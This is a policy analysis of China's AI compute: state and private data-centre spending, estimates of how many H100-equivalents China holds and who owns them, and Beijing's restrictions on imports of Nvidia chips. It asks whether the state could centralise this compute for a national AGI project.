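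Under its present rules and with its present users, the network looks more like a public utility than a means of centralising compute. The party could seize it later, but it could do the same with almost any infrastructure in China. Changes to the platform's rules would be the most informative sign of a shift. If Beijing required private cloud companies to connect, ranked users for times of shortage, or let officials interrupt a paying customer's job, the network would become a means of centralising compute even without new cables or data centres.

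## Who pays for the data centres and who holds the compute

A government can redirect compute more easily if it paid for the data centres or owns the companies that run them. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan that would give the Chinese state a much larger role in both the funding and the ownership. Private companies now spend about as much each year as would be spent under the plan. The largest site that outsiders have measured has only about 7% of the compute in China.

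### The two-trillion-yuan plan

According to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, using mainly Chinese technology, and link China's scattered sites into one network by 2028. Most of the money would come from state investment funds and central government debt, including special bonds that typically run for more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. Including work on the power grid, the total could reach 5 trillion yuan or more.

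Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage and details could change. The 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it is unclear how their data centres would fit into the state network.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objected the next day that the sum dated from January 2025. The NDRC, NDA and MIIT had just issued guidelines on data infrastructure, and officials told the press that the work would bring in about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium is right about the number, but the two statements may not describe the same money. The officials were forecasting total investment from all sources, while Bloomberg's sources described a state-led budget that excludes private firms. Bloomberg's story did add new information about who would pay for the data centres and who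 would run them.

Beijing does not appear to have published the plan since. When the NDRC gave its estimate of 4 trillion yuan for the computing network in July, it urged builders to match projects to demand, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). In September MIIT gave a figure of 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure, as reported in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The sums cover different things:

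| Date | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2 trillion yuan over five years | Officials' forecast of total investment in data infrastructure |
| June 2026 | 2 trillion yuan over five years | Draft state plan for data centres, without private firms |
| July 2026 | 4 trillion yuan in 2026–2030 | New investment in the computing network |
| September 2026 | 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030 | Information infrastructure, in MIIT's plan for the telecoms industry |

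Published accounts of the later plans do not say that most of the work is reserved for the state carriers. The November roadmap supports "computing power providers" in general when they build large clusters, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026). Bloomberg's account is probably still partly right, because The Straits Times lists government bonds and policy banks among the funding sources for the Six Networks, alongside companies and private investors. It is unclear whether the state will pay for most of the data centres or only some.

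Trivium also calls the sum "peanuts". Spread evenly, it comes to $59 billion a year. Four American companies, including Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend about $725 billion on AI in 2026, 12 times as much. But this compares Chinese state money with American private money, and leaves out what Alibaba and ByteDance spend.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry in the group's data centre directory, estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia cost $8.4 billion and has the compute of 123,000 H100s. That is about $68,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power equipment. At that price, $59 billion a year would pay for about 860,000 H100-equivalents annually, nearly half the compute that China is thought to have had on its own soil at the end of 2025. Chinese factories may not be able to supply that many chips.

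### What private companies spend

The plan's 400 billion yuan a year is only slightly more than the combined capital spending of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2025. That spending also covers things other than AI, but much of it now goes to data centres.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150 billion yuan | 160 billion planned |
| Alibaba | 126 billion (year to March 2026) | 67.7 billion from April to June |
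| Tencent | 79.2 billion | 84.7 billion from January to June |
| Baidu | – | 11.4 billion from April to June |

ByteDance's figures come from an early budget that set aside 85 billion yuan for AI processors in 2026, as reported by the Financial Times and relayed by Crypto News Navigator. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* quotes an investor who thinks the company has an advantage over Alibaba and Tencent because it has no public shareholders. Alibaba's spending rose from 86 billion yuan the year before, mostly for cloud computing and data centres, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. The June-quarter figures are company disclosures cited by Caixin Global (2026).

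Tencent's spending is evidence against the state steering chips away from private buyers. In the June quarter of 2026 the company spent 176% more than a year earlier, which would have been difficult if officials were giving other buyers priority. Its spending had grown by only 3% in 2025, missing its own target. According to China Securities Journal (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of chips and told investors that for a long time the company had wanted to buy them but could not. The state may have been directing chips to other users then, but US export controls explain the shortage equally well.

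The ratings agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025, Caixin Global reports. The six largest American cloud companies are expected to spend over $785 billion in 2026. If the Chinese state added $59 billion a year to private spending, American spending would still be three and a half to four times the Chinese total. The gap in capacity may be narrower, since land and construction cost less in China.

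Moody's expects some Chinese companies building data centres to spend more than their businesses bring in, and in August Alibaba planned to raise HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) for its AI strategy by selling new shares. Investors who buy such shares expect the data centres to earn money from customers. If the government took over a large part of the data centres, it would have to compensate the companies or leave them to cover the costs.

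### The official total

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to figures from a conference in Hunan province that the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) reported. Chinese officials measure this at 16-bit precision, or at least did so for the June 2025 total that Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is about 990 trillion at 16 bits. So:

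2,592 × 10^18 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.6 million H100-equivalents

The result depends heavily on which numerical precision the operators reported. Most accelerators run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so if every operator had reported the 8-bit speed, the same total would correspond to only 1.3 million H100s. Mixed reporting would give a figure in between.

The growth of the official total also looks odd. An increase of 146% implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. By the end of December the total was 1,590, a rise of 536 in three months. It then reached 1,880 in March, according to Huanqiu, and 2,185 in June, so growth fell to about 300 a quarter. Adding 536 EFLOPS would take about 670,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the number China had acquired since production began at 650,000, so new chips probably don't explain the whole jump. Officials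 may have started to count more sites, or the two agencies behind the figures may use different methods.

Even a correct count would overstate how much compute is useful for frontier AI. The count adds up chips' peak speeds, so ten thousand old chips with little memory can count for as much as a few thousand modern ones. A data centre may also appear twice when one company owns the chips and another owns the building. Blackridge Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* describes a site that the two companies launched jointly, using Alibaba's chips. They could both report it. How far officials correct for this is unknown.

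### Independent estimates

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled and made, and those its companies rent abroad, up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
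| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to 1.8 million. The official total for the end of 2025 converts to 1.6 million, so it is believable as a measure of peak speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled chips, about a third of China's compute, which implies a similar total of near 2 million. A companion article in ChinaTalk works backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also arrives at 2.8 million, but its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match may be a coincidence.

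China's share of the world's AI compute depends on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% at the end of 2025, but excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would be 9% of the 20 million that Epoch counted worldwide, and its full figure of 2.8 million would be 14%. Tao cites an earlier Epoch estimate of roughly 15%. Epoch attributes 71% of the worldwide total to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle).

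These shares limit what centralisation could achieve. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's own figures for electric power that the company uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If Beijing had given one developer every accelerator inside China at the end of 2025, turning off every chatbot and recommendation system to do so, that developer would have had about as much compute as OpenAI.

### Who owns the chips

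Nobody has published a breakdown of China's accelerators by owner. Epoch groups all Chinese customers together in its ownership data and has left the division between them for later work. Spending figures allow a rough estimate for the largest companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $50 billion in 2025. If half of that went on AI data centres in China, at the same cost per unit of compute as the Inner Mongolian site, they added around 370,000 H100-equivalents that year, a fifth of the national stock. They also own chips from earlier years, so they probably hold a large share of the total, and perhaps the largest share of the good chips.

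Epoch has estimated the size of three Chinese data centres:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab (Inner Mongolia) | 123,000 | Possibly ByteDance |
| Huawei, Horinger (Inner Mongolia) | 81,000 | Huawei |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei (Hebei) | 32,000 | Alibaba |

Together they have about 13% of the compute inside China. Epoch AI may have missed larger sites, because it relies on satellite images and public documents. Only three of the 86 sites in its data are Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, attributes this to the limits of what outsiders can verify. The American sites are far bigger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

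The Ulanqab site is nonetheless big enough for frontier work. Epoch thinks it uses Huawei's 910C chips, and its 123,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 160,000 of them. On the assumptions used earlier for the Grok 4 training run, these chips would finish that run in about 130 days. Epoch projects that the site will more than triple by late 2027, to the equivalent of roughly 500,000 of the 910C chips, which is within the range of 414,000 to 620,000 estimated earlier for a whole frontier project. VNET, which runs the site, has said it is oriented towards large language models and can handle training.

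If ByteDance does own the chips, a private company could soon have a single very large site, which is one of the signs of an AGI project, without a state project behind it. Epoch marks both the owner and the user as speculative. Control of the land, buildings and chips also appears to be divided among several parties, since VNET signed the campus agreement with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings.

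The state carriers are harder to assess. China Daily reports that China Mobile is building sites that will draw a gigawatt or more, but Epoch has no estimate for any site the carriers own. The carriers lease space and sell cloud services, and also run their own AI, so a chip in a carrier's building may belong to someone else.

City and provincial governments hold compute through companies they own. Their plans can be ambitious. In June 2026 the government of Chongqing, a south-western city of over 30 million people, set a target of 100,000 PFLOPS of schedulable AI compute by 2027, nearly as much as the NDA's national platform could schedule at the end of 2025. It supports companies that want to build a "token factory", with clusters of ten thousand cards, at a Chongqing base in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometres away. A city government with its own clusters, customers and scheduling system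 will want a say in who uses the clusters.

The start-ups that train many of China's best models used to own little compute. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* finds that they are building data centres as well as renting compute from Alibaba and ByteDance, which are also their competitors. DeepSeek and Zhipu are each building a site of at least a gigawatt in northern China, according to Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*, which draws on research by BloombergNEF. At the Ulanqab site's ratio of power to compute, a gigawatt of computers would equal more than half a million H100s. Two rival start-ups with a huge campus each would make ownership of compute more dispersed, even though both sites would look like an AGI project in satellite images. Neither company would have much reason to build one if it expected a state project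 to supply its chips.

Inner Mongolia has gone furthest in concentrating compute in one place. It had about a seventh of the national total in May, Global Times reports. Even there, the compute has many owners. About 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in the region in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. Ulanqab's high-tech zone has boulevards named after Alibaba and Huawei, and one named after Apple because the American company has a data centre there.

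The number of large clusters is growing too. The NDA counted 42 at the end of 2025, as reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By September 2026 China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to 24 Chasa. If each had exactly 10,000 chips as fast as the 910C, they would provide 416 EFLOPS, or 16% of the official total. The real share is probably higher, since some sites have many times that number of chips.

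### Empty racks and scarce chips

China has too many data centres but too little compute. The Korea Times reports that, according to a commentary in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, 71.4% of the racks in China's data centres were occupied at the end of June 2026. Occupied racks contain equipment, but that equipment may be idle. Yet Tencent's head of cloud services told China Securities Journal the same month that a shortage of compute was holding back the company's AI services.

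Part of the explanation is that many racks supply too little power for AI servers. Chinese statistics count a "standard rack" as one that supplies 2.5 kilowatts, enough for a few ordinary servers. A machine with eight of Huawei's 910C chips needs almost 12 kilowatts at the rate used earlier, and more intensive cooling. The Korea Times reports that SemiAnalysis found older data centres are often physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert. This may also explain why China's data centres had more than half the electrical capacity of America's at the end of 2025 (28 gigawatts against 52, by figures Caixin Global cites), but China had such a small share of the AI chips.

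The other part is how local governments built the centres. After ChatGPT appeared, many cities wanted their own AI computing centre and often started building before they had found customers. By October 2024, many of the centres were far from the cities where AI firms worked and had the wrong mix of chips, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). Two years later, Study Times also complained that some centres had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with newer models, while advanced compute remained scarce.

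Surplus electricity also encouraged construction. The largest data centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), regions like these also waste the most wind and solar power because the grid cannot use it all. Data centres are partly a way for such regions to sell electricity.

Subsidies make weak projects look viable. Suppose a centre has to rent out 60% of its capacity to recover the cost of its chips. If the city pays 30% of that cost, the centre needs to rent out only 42%. Compute vouchers have a similar effect, because they let a centre fill capacity that nobody would rent at full price. Both measures help small firms, but they also keep chips in places where a planner choosing sites for frontier training would never have put them.

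How much of the time the chips are in use is harder to establish. A manager at the Sugon subsidiary that runs the supercomputing internet's Zhengzhou node said that better scheduling had raised use across the network from under 50% to full capacity, according to Guiyang Daily (2026). Sugon has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such systems, and no network stays full for long. The starting figure is easier to believe, and it means that more than half of the capacity was unused while leading companies looked for more.

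Many of these idle chips are too old or too scattered for frontier training, which limits their value as a reserve for an AGI project.

### Wuhu and Ulanqab

The best-known attempt to consolidate this compute is at Wuhu, a city on the Yangtze west of Shanghai. *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, a Tom's Hardware article that follows a Financial Times report, describes a "data island" on 760 acres of farmland. An executive at one of the suppliers compared it to Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project in the United States. The city offers to pay up to 30% of the cost of AI chips.

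Tom's Hardware's headline presents the project as a way to centralise AI compute. The project would bring data centres together physically, but Huawei and the three state-owned carriers would each own their own. These data centres would mostly run finished models for users in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing, while existing remote centres would do more of the training. If costs matched those of the VNET site in Ulanqab, $37 billion would pay for about 540,000 H100-equivalents, or 135,000 per company in an equal split. That would be a large increase in scale.

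Wuhu is also part of a wider scheme to link remote data centres so that their owners can sell spare capacity. Local governments had been reluctant to give up underused chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing's remedy is to leave the chips where they are and connect the sites with Huawei's networking technology. A leadership determined to centralise compute could have overruled the local governments and moved the best chips to Wuhu.

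Xi's visit to Ulanqab in October showed that he wants more data centres and less waste. He told officials to run finished projects efficiently and complete the next ones on schedule, according to state broadcaster CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026). The city had signed 109 computing projects by August. Xi also warned against disorderly expansion and development that ignored local conditions, The Korea Times reports. He asked for closer coordination of computing with electricity and water, according to CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*. This is pressing because the region is prone to drought.

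Study Times took up the warning on 25 November, writing that computing centres are easy to build but hard to put to use, and that failed projects could weigh on local state companies and create financial risks. Beijing has spent years cleaning up hidden debt, which local governments keep off their official books. Official figures show this debt falling from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, as Beijing replaced much of the debt with official bonds. Beijing would not want a new wave of bad loans for data centres.

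In its commentary, the party's main training school also argued that markets should decide where resources go, though it might have been expected to respond to local waste by calling for central allocation. The commentary came out the day after authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a supporter of the city's AI industry, and shares in Chinese chip companies fell sharply. The announcement named no companies, so it is weak evidence of a change in AI policy.

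### What dispersed ownership means for centralisation

Of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, Beijing could seize only the 1.8 million in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the chips they rent abroad for large training runs, because of the delay over long distances. This is not a strong objection, since a run inside one foreign data centre needs fast links only within that building. But the US government could cut off access, and a secret project would be unlikely to keep its model on a server in another country.

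The total is close to the 3 million H100-equivalents that *AI 2027* assigned to China for mid-2026, but in that scenario one collective was using almost half of them by then. Half of the compute inside China would be 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than the capacity of seven sites the size of VNET's in Ulanqab. Beijing would have to get it from many private companies, state companies and local governments, which are still buying chips for themselves.

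A project that only had to match a training run like Grok 4's would be easier. The state could pay one company for exclusive use of a large campus. Dispersed ownership would protect other users from losing their chips in this case, but it would not stop the state from choosing one company to work with, and each new gigawatt campus gives the state another option.

The plan Bloomberg reported would change who holds China's compute more than any pooling of existing chips. At the Ulanqab price, 2 trillion yuan would buy about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what China had on its own soil at the end of 2025. The carriers would run most of them, and the party appoints the carriers' top managers, so Beijing could give a developer an enormous amount of compute without taking chips from Alibaba or ByteDance. However, Liu Wenqiang, a deputy head of a state research centre for the information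 industry, expects 85% of China's AI compute to be used for running finished models by 2030, according to 24 Chasa. Out of a forecast total of nearly 10,000 EFLOPS, that would leave about 1,500 for training and everything else, almost as much as the whole country had at the end of 2025.

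## What China's rules on foreign chips show

The quickest way for China to add compute is to buy it from Nvidia. Twice since 2025 Washington has lifted a ban on a chip that Chinese companies wanted, and both times Beijing discouraged or blocked most of the purchases. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and intended to reach it first, would probably take every good chip on offer. The refusals are therefore better evidence of Beijing's priorities than speeches are, because Beijing gave up compute by making them.

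### What Washington has allowed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with chips that stayed just within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these, the H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). A later one, the H20, has only about 15% of an H100's speed but more memory, so it suits inference much better than training.

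The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would also allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, which makes it a good training chip. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained blocked.

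Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into force on 15 January. It replaced a presumption that the US government would refuse a licence with a review of each case. The conditions are strict:

- China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers have.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before export.
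- The buyer must screen its own users, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places.

By the time Washington was approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing's permission was the harder one to get. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the export control bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

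### The measures of 2025

The Chinese measures vary a lot in how well outsiders can confirm them. Only the first one below is public.

| Date | Issuing body | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | CAC | Summons to Nvidia over the H20 | Notice on the CAC's website |
| July and August 2025 | "Chinese authorities" | Notices telling companies to avoid the H20 | Unnamed sources |
| August 2025 | Not named | At least 50% Chinese chips in data centres | Press report |
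| November 2025 | Not named | No foreign accelerators in state-funded data centres | Press report |
| June 2026 | NDRC | At least 80% domestic technology in the national data centre network | Unnamed sources, describing a draft |
| By August 2026 | Not named | Import licences for the H200, case by case | Press reports |

The CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the H20 ban ended and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator cited unnamed American experts who believed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It also pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

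The summons carried little legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, and that any fine would probably have been at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The more serious threat was a formal security review. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

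Chinese officials then privately discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), they sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks and were firmest about government and national security work. They did not ban purchases, so a private company with ordinary customers still had some freedom to order.

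The rules for whole data centres were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that Beijing required data centres to buy at least half of their chips locally from August 2025, and by November had barred state-funded projects from using foreign accelerators. Officials reportedly told builders of projects less than 30% complete to remove chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Removing chips already paid for delays a data centre and adds nothing to China's compute, so the instruction is a stronger sign of Beijing's priorities than a warning about future orders. But the account is second-hand, and it is unclear how many sites complied.

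On its own, the H20 episode would be weak evidence that China is not racing to AGI. Nvidia had hoped to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips. Half a million H20s would have been only about as fast as 75,000 H100s, though their memory would have made them more useful for inference than that figure suggests. Leaders racing to AGI could therefore have turned down the H20s without losing much training capacity, but they would have lost a lot by turning down H200s.

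### The H200 at the border

Before the January rule took effect, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Shipments had still not started in early June. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had American licences but hardly any chips had arrived.

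Beijing then loosened its restrictions slightly. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Washington's licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. That condition probably came from Beijing, since the American rule of January offers case-by-case review only for users inside China and Macau.

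About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small numbers had entered by indirect routes, but Beijing had not approved imports in volume. Neither MIIT nor the NDRC answered questions about it.

The stockpile, if the number is right, equals a third of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that China is thought to have had on its own soil at the end of 2025. At 35% of peak speed, it could complete the Grok 4 training run in four weeks:

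5 × 10^26 ÷ (600,000 × 0.35 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.4 × 10^6 seconds

The number may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure includes other models as well as the H200. If each chip cost $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Deliveries before that quarter had been tiny, so either most of the chips in Hong Kong did not yet count as sales, or the two sources overestimated. A stock of 200,000 would still be large enough to matter.

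On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company no longer shipped licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused to accept deliveries before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Prices suggest that the border controls work. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Rising demand explains some of the increase, but the price would hardly have tripled if large numbers of chips were getting past the border. But the controls are not absolute. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found a university procurement notice from October that openly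 lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each.

In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the US rules. The order's list price is more than $35 billion, over half of what Moody's says China's leading technology companies invested in 2025. It is unclear whether Beijing will allow the cards in. If it does, its objection to foreign chips is much narrower than its treatment of the H200 suggests, and a large part of China's inference will run on American hardware.

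### The 80% rule

The NDRC's draft plan for a national network of data centres proposes the most ambitious limit on foreign chips. It would require at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips, to come from local suppliers, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). The only evidence for this rule comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the rule may not cover data centres that private companies pay for themselves.

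The rule's effect on Nvidia and AMD would depend on what officials measure, though press reports describe it as a lockout. If they count chips, one in five could be foreign. If they count spending on all technology, the limit could be looser still. For example, if accelerators made up 60% of a project's technology spending and everything else were Chinese, the project could spend its whole 20% foreign allowance on Nvidia chips, which would be a third of its accelerator budget. On paper, both versions are milder than the complete ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded projects that Tom's Hardware reported for November 2025. The rule and the ban might apply together, with the 20% foreign allowance going to memory, networking and software.

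In May 2026 nine Chinese AI chips, from makers including Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a security review allowing their use in sensitive sectors. Together with a guaranteed 80% of a large state programme, this gives Chinese chipmakers customers even if their products are not the best available. The Next Web compares this support to the campaigns that built up national champions such as Huawei.

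A planner who cared only about training the strongest model by 2028 would not choose chips by country of origin. Tom's Hardware reports that officials steered DeepSeek towards training on Huawei hardware, and that the company eventually went back to Nvidia. It is doubtful that Chinese factories can supply the required 80%, so the rule could leave the new data centres with fewer chips than their budgets would otherwise buy.

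### Smuggled chips and rented compute

China also gets American compute by routes that need no import licence, including smuggling. Estimates of the stock of smuggled chips range from about 450,000 to 660,000 H100-equivalents. These chips often pass through third countries. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* describes Taiwan's first arrests of suspected AI chip smugglers, in May 2026. Investigators think the group sent Nvidia servers through Japan to Hong Kong. Prosecutors could charge them only with document fraud, because exporting the chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan.

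Chinese companies get more compute by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them in. A Chinese company can pay a data centre in Malaysia to use Nvidia chips that it could not legally import, and until November 2026 US rules did little to stop this. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that, without new rules, overseas rental would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Chinese developers use these overseas data centres to train models as well as to run them, which counts against ChinaTalk's doubt about training abroad.

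Suspicion has centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule against both routes:

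- Data centres outside the United States need an American licence to provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese companies, and must identify their end users.
- Exporters need new licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.
- Chinese companies may still rent chips for recommendation systems, and may still use data centres inside the United States.

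Chip suppliers reportedly went further than the rule. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that suppliers told specialised AI cloud companies to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. Nvidia had previously refused only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule the next day and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing therefore objects when Washington stops Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but it stops most of those companies from importing the same chips. These positions are compatible because renting chips abroad gives companies compute without putting American hardware into Chinese infrastructure. The ministry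 may also have objected on principle, since it opposes almost every American export control and loses nothing by protesting.

### Which developers received approval

Whoever issues import licences for chips decides which companies get more compute, so a government that had picked a lead developer could use the licences to favour it without announcing its choice.

The reported approvals favour certain companies. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. ByteDance and Tencent received the first ones. Smaller developers appear much less often in these reports. But the US government had already restricted sales to ten buyers, so it did some of the selecting.

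The large companies appear to have received fairly even shares, with several getting about 10,000 chips each. A company with only that many H200s would need four and a half years to complete Grok 4's training run, while a developer with all 200,000 would need 12 weeks. Officials appear to have rationed the chips among rivals, as they might any scarce import, and no published account names a company that received most of them. But reports cover only part of the imports, so a large approval for one developer could have gone unnoticed for some months.

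Under the conditions described in the July report, officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and prioritise Chinese processors for inference. This is a sensible way to use a small number of good foreign chips, because Chinese alternatives are weakest in training. It also shows that Beijing cares about the quality of its leading models and will bend its own rules to some extent to protect it. Of all the procurement evidence, this is the most consistent with an ambition to reach the frontier.

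### Why Beijing might refuse good chips

The obvious explanation for the rules is self-reliance. Officials want Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, write software for them and put up with their faults until they improve. Extra Nvidia H200s would take few sales from Huawei today, because Chinese chipmakers can already sell nearly everything they make. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC, China's main chip foundry, is using more than 93% of the capacity of its most advanced stable production line. The H200s would do more harm later, because engineers who can get Nvidia chips have little reason to learn Huawei's tools. If that is Beijing's reasoning, it is accepting less compute now in exchange for a stronger chip industry in several years.

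Others see the restrictions as bargaining. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the CAC's summons came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. Chips and Chinese rare earths have been part of the same truce ever since, and a negotiator might refuse the H200 in the hope of getting Blackwell. Bargaining may well explain when Beijing acts, but it is less convincing as the main motive, because the restrictions have lasted more than a year, through three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 alone. China's commerce ministry also denied that Beijing had asked Washington to release the H20.

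Chinese officials' fear of backdoors is probably sincere. Ten days before the summons, China's state security ministry publicly warned about hidden functions in foreign chips and suggested domestic ones for sensitive posts. The January rule could only have increased the suspicion, since it sends every batch of H200s through an American laboratory. Security concerns explain why officials were strictest about government work, but not why they would reserve the H200 for training, where a government worried about espionage would least want a compromised chip.

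Washington's reversals also give Beijing reason to worry about a sudden cut-off. But that worry alone would favour stockpiling chips while they are available. Chinese companies seem to have reached that conclusion, and Beijing held them back. Fear of a cut-off justifies refusing chips only if officials also believe that easy access would weaken the effort to replace them, so this explanation still depends on the goal of self-reliance.

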